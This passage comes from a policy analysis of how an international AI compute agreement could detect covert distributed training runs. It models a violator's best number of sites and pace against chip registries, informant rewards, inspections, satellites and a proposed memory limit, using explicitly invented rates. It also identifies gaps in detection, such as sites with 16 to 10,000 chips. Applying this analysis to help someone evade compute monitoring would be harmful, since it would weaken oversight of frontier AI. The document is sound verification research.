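Here a is the risk of setting up one site, for example through a suspicious chip purchase. The risk b comes with each month the project exists, for example from an informant in the central team. The risk c comes with each month that each site operates, for example from random inspections. Since T = K/N, the expected number is also

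aN + bK/N + cK.

More sites increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, a − bK/N², is zero, so the violator's best number of sites is

N = √(bK/a).

The last term is the same at any pace. If discoveries happen independently, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−expected discoveries).

For K, take the cheapest configuration Rahman found for 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 34 sites for 740 days, or 827 site-months. Nobody has measured the other quantities, so the following rates are invented: a = 0.01 per site and b = 0.05 per month. The table leaves out the last term:

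| Running time | Sites | Expected discoveries from setting up sites | Expected discoveries from elapsed time | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 138 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 13 months | 64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 28% |
| 24 months | 34 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 21% |

The run that is hardest to detect takes about 13 months, when the two risks are equal. Any length from 8 to 20 months still gives the violator at least a 24% chance of escaping detection. A longer run adds risk here, whereas in the plutonium game time only added measurement error, so the slowest diversion was the safest.

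Treating K as fixed overstates a fast run's chance of escape, because efficiency in Rahman's simulator drops from 37% with 34 sites to 26% with 101. If efficiency keeps falling at that rate, a six-month run needs about 275 sites, not 138, and its chance of escape drops from 19% to 5%. The violator's best choice is then about 57 sites for 17 months, with a 24% chance of escape. The last term then also depends on pace, since a fast run uses more site-months.

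A more basic weakness is that the model gives every project the same risk of exposure. Suppose half of all violators have staff who may talk, with b = 0.1, and the other half have staff who never do. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of escape over 24 months rises from 21% to 39%, making the two-year run safer for the violator than the 13-month one. Such lasting concealment is plausible. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of power meters, the evidence against 25 of the disguised runs did not grow on average, so their continuous test would never have flagged them.

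### Purchase records and chip registries

Checks on buying and owning chips mainly raise a, so they work best against a violator who sets up many sites quickly. A chip registry requires owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against scattered training, which needs more chips than a conventional run.

A trusted server could also check roughly where registered chips are by sending each one a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. If many chips stopped answering, that would itself be a warning. But existing chips lack this mechanism, and manufacturers can add it only to those with suitable firmware. A violator could therefore run older, untracked chips for years.

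Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 64 sites in the example need about 1,000 chips, a tenth of a percent of that million. New chips would be easier to track. Only a few companies make the essential components, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if the forbidden run is small.

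Investigators can also trace payments. Rahman compares a scattered run to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, which banks already look for. He thinks private buyers in market economies could hardly hide purchases of several hundred million dollars. But the $1.6 million of hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much easier to pass off as ordinary business. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to sell or rent to a covert project. These might work better than tracing payments when purchases are small, because they don't depend on the size of the transaction.

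### Informants and intelligence

A reward for informants mainly raises b, since every extra month gives someone in the project another chance to talk. Rahman wants a reward scheme for unauthorised training runs, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. He reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to do something similar for violations of chip export rules.

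Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret run may be afraid of what it could produce, which would give them a reason to report it even without a reward. The researchers are wary of paying informants because a government might see this as bribing its citizens to betray their country. Yonadav Shavit's earlier work on monitoring training, discussed below, relies on inspecting chips, whereas informants can reveal a project whose chips nobody knows about. Informants also require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies and interviews, as feasible in less than a year.

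Rahman argues that a scattered run is unusually exposed to informants because each site needs people to install and maintain it. Installers add to a and maintenance staff add to c, so a good reward scheme for informants works against both fast and slow runs. That makes reward schemes the most versatile of the checks, at least against companies. A state can choose loyal staff and punish informants' families, and Rahman rates reward schemes as highly effective against private violators but weak against states.

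Intelligence agencies can look for the people working on a covert project before they find its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes identifying people likely to take part in forbidden research, watching for unusual hiring, and making fake recruitment offers to find researchers willing to join. These methods would be more likely to expose a project that must hire a large team quickly than one that hires a few people over a year, so recruitment checks belong with purchase records.

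### Inspections

Random inspections raise c. If they gave each site a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery each month, the expected number of discoveries in the example would rise by 0.83, whatever pace the violator chose. The 13-month run's chance of escaping discovery would fall from 28% to 12%.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a check that covers both fast and slow runs on chips that inspectors can sample. Inspectors pick chips at random and look for stored snapshots of a model's weights. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the violator, because the snapshots stay on the chip after the run ends. Even when he stretched the run to 100 times its length, the probability of detection fell by less than 5%.

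Inspectors cannot randomly sample chips that are missing from the list, so to find hidden sites they would have to choose among buildings. A site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, which he puts at 18 a year. If inspectors visited 18 of a million possible buildings each year, they would have about a one-in-800 chance of finding any part of the run. Giving each site a one-in-a-thousand chance of being inspected each month would take 1,000 inspections a month.

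Inspectors carry out challenge inspections at short notice at places they suspect, so these inspections are mainly a way to follow up leads. Their value depends on what one site reveals about the others. If an inspector finds 16 chips, the owner can say that they belong to a small legal business. If inspectors could link only one in four discovered sites to the wider run, the effective value of a would drop to 0.0025, and the violator's best choice would be to use 129 sites for about six months, with a 53% chance of escape. Being able to trace a network from one site could matter as much as finding sites.

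Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing some sites. He sees little chance of tracing the sites through their internet traffic, because each would send and receive less than 40 megabits a second, and the violator could encrypt the traffic, vary its timing and route it through other servers.

Deciding how many inspections are enough is partly a political question. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also spy. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Visits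 to AI sites would raise a similar problem, since they could expose trade or military secrets.

### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites and power-grid records can reveal only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts. That many chips need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100s, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

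The limit rests mainly on one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the classifier looked for data centres nobody was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, about 130 megawatts, without drawing on the public grid.

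Large-site monitoring still removes the violator's quickest option. A hall with 10,000 H100s could finish the 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month, leaving informants almost no time to report it. A violator who fears detection by satellite has to use smaller sites or take longer.

The violator need not limit each site to 16 chips, however. A single building with 1,000 H100s, about as many chips as in the 64-site example, would finish sooner, in nine and a half months, with none of the efficiency losses of scattered training. It would also need fewer staff, and satellites might well miss it. But an unregistered cluster of 1,000 chips would be an obvious breach of the rules, whereas he could deny the purpose of any one small site. The proposed monitoring is therefore weak for sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips, and registries and informants would have to cover them.

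### How the violator responds

The checks so far compare as follows. The last two columns give Rahman's own judgements, which are qualitative, and he does not rate satellite images separately:

| Check | Main term | Pace it hinders most | Against private violators | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | a | Fast, with many sites | High | Medium |
| Rewards for informants | b, partly a and c | Slow | High | Low |
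| Challenge inspections | c, once there is a lead | About equal | Medium | Medium |
| Satellite images | Large sites only | Fast, at one site | – | – |

As with the safeguards tests, a violator who knows which check is strong will change his pace. With the invented rates, his best replies are:

| Change in the checks | Sites | Months | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 13 | 28% |
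| Twice the risk per site (a) | 45 | 18 | 16% |
| Twice the risk per month (b) | 91 | 9 | 16% |
| Both | 64 | 13 | 8% |

Better purchase records make the violator slow down, and better rewards for informants make him hurry. Changing pace gains him little. If he had kept to 64 sites after *a* doubled, his chance of success would have been 14.5% instead of 16%.

At the violator's best pace, the expected number of discoveries is 2√(abK) + cK. The checks on sites and on time affect this number only through their product, so improving either by 10% has the same effect. An inspectorate should therefore spend its next dollar on whichever check is cheaper to improve by a given percentage, usually the one it has neglected. With no informants, a two-year run would escape detection 71% of the time, and with no checks on setting up sites, a six-month run would escape detection 74% of the time.

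The calculation leaves out false tips. A generous reward would attract some, and investigating them would take inspectors away from better leads, just as false alarms do in a plutonium plant.

### The proposed memory limit

Another way to expose a covert run is to force it to use more sites. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman and Scher work, proposed a change to its draft agreement that would do this. The original rule counted only computing power, so a site could stay below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and still have a lot of memory. Fifty older A100 chips, for example, are just under the limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. A site like that can hold a larger model, which avoids much of the loss from scattered training.

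MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeds either this limit or the original one. Under the original rule, an inspector who found one small site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a network. With the memory limit, 50 unregistered A100s in one room would be a violation even without that proof. Ordinary workstations and eight-chip servers would stay exempt.

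MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the cost increase at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the increase in sites at fivefold for a model of equal quality. His two figures must describe different cases, because a site with 16 H100s costs about $0.8 million in his simulator, so adding 50% to the original $31 million pays for about 57 sites, not 170.

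With 57 sites instead of 34 for two years, the violator's best chance of escape falls from 28% to 19%, and with five times as many sites it falls to 6%. In both cases, the limit increases K, which strengthens all the other checks, and the violator cannot avoid the limit by changing pace.

The new limit doesn't affect every run, though. Rahman's cheapest configurations for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP use sites with exactly 16 H100s, which the limit still allows. Even at 10²⁵ FLOP, the effect depends on the internet connection. At 300 megabits a second instead of 100, his cheapest configuration is 23 sites with 16 H100s each, for $18.6 million. The model would be worse, equivalent to one from a conventional run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6.4 × 10²⁴. Rahman says that faster internet would cost almost nothing compared with the chips.

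The smallest forbidden run is the hardest to catch. By the earlier estimate, a violator could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with about nine sites in six months. At the invented rates, he would escape detection 68% of the time, because there are few sites to find and little time to find them.

MIRI, which campaigns for this kind of treaty, nevertheless concludes that all the methods together make it "highly unlikely" that a violator could keep a scattered run secret. It gives no estimated discovery rates to support this. Part of its argument is that the violator would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, but the largest configuration in Rahman's main results has 4,706 sites, and the cheapest one that breaks the agreement has two.

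### How long a covert run might stay hidden

An independent estimate of how long such a run would stay hidden would be more useful than invented rates, but there doesn't seem to be one, and the closest figures measure something else.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts the secret nuclear weapons programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024 and gets a rate of 0.11 a year, or about four in 34 years. This discovery rate does not show how long each programme had been running, and it cannot include any that nobody found. Estimating b would require the start and discovery dates of each programme. Even with those dates, a weapons programme with its own reactors or enrichment plants would be a poor guide to a few racks of chips in an office.

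The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval, quoted in a comment under the group's post *additional research for plan a*, assumes competent work on both sides. The median at the time was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the same discussion. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

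If that estimate is roughly right, the pace of the run would hardly matter for a state that prepared early. At 40% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours. The inspectorate's best chance would be to notice chips disappearing in the months before the run, when the state could again choose between taking many at once and a few at a time.
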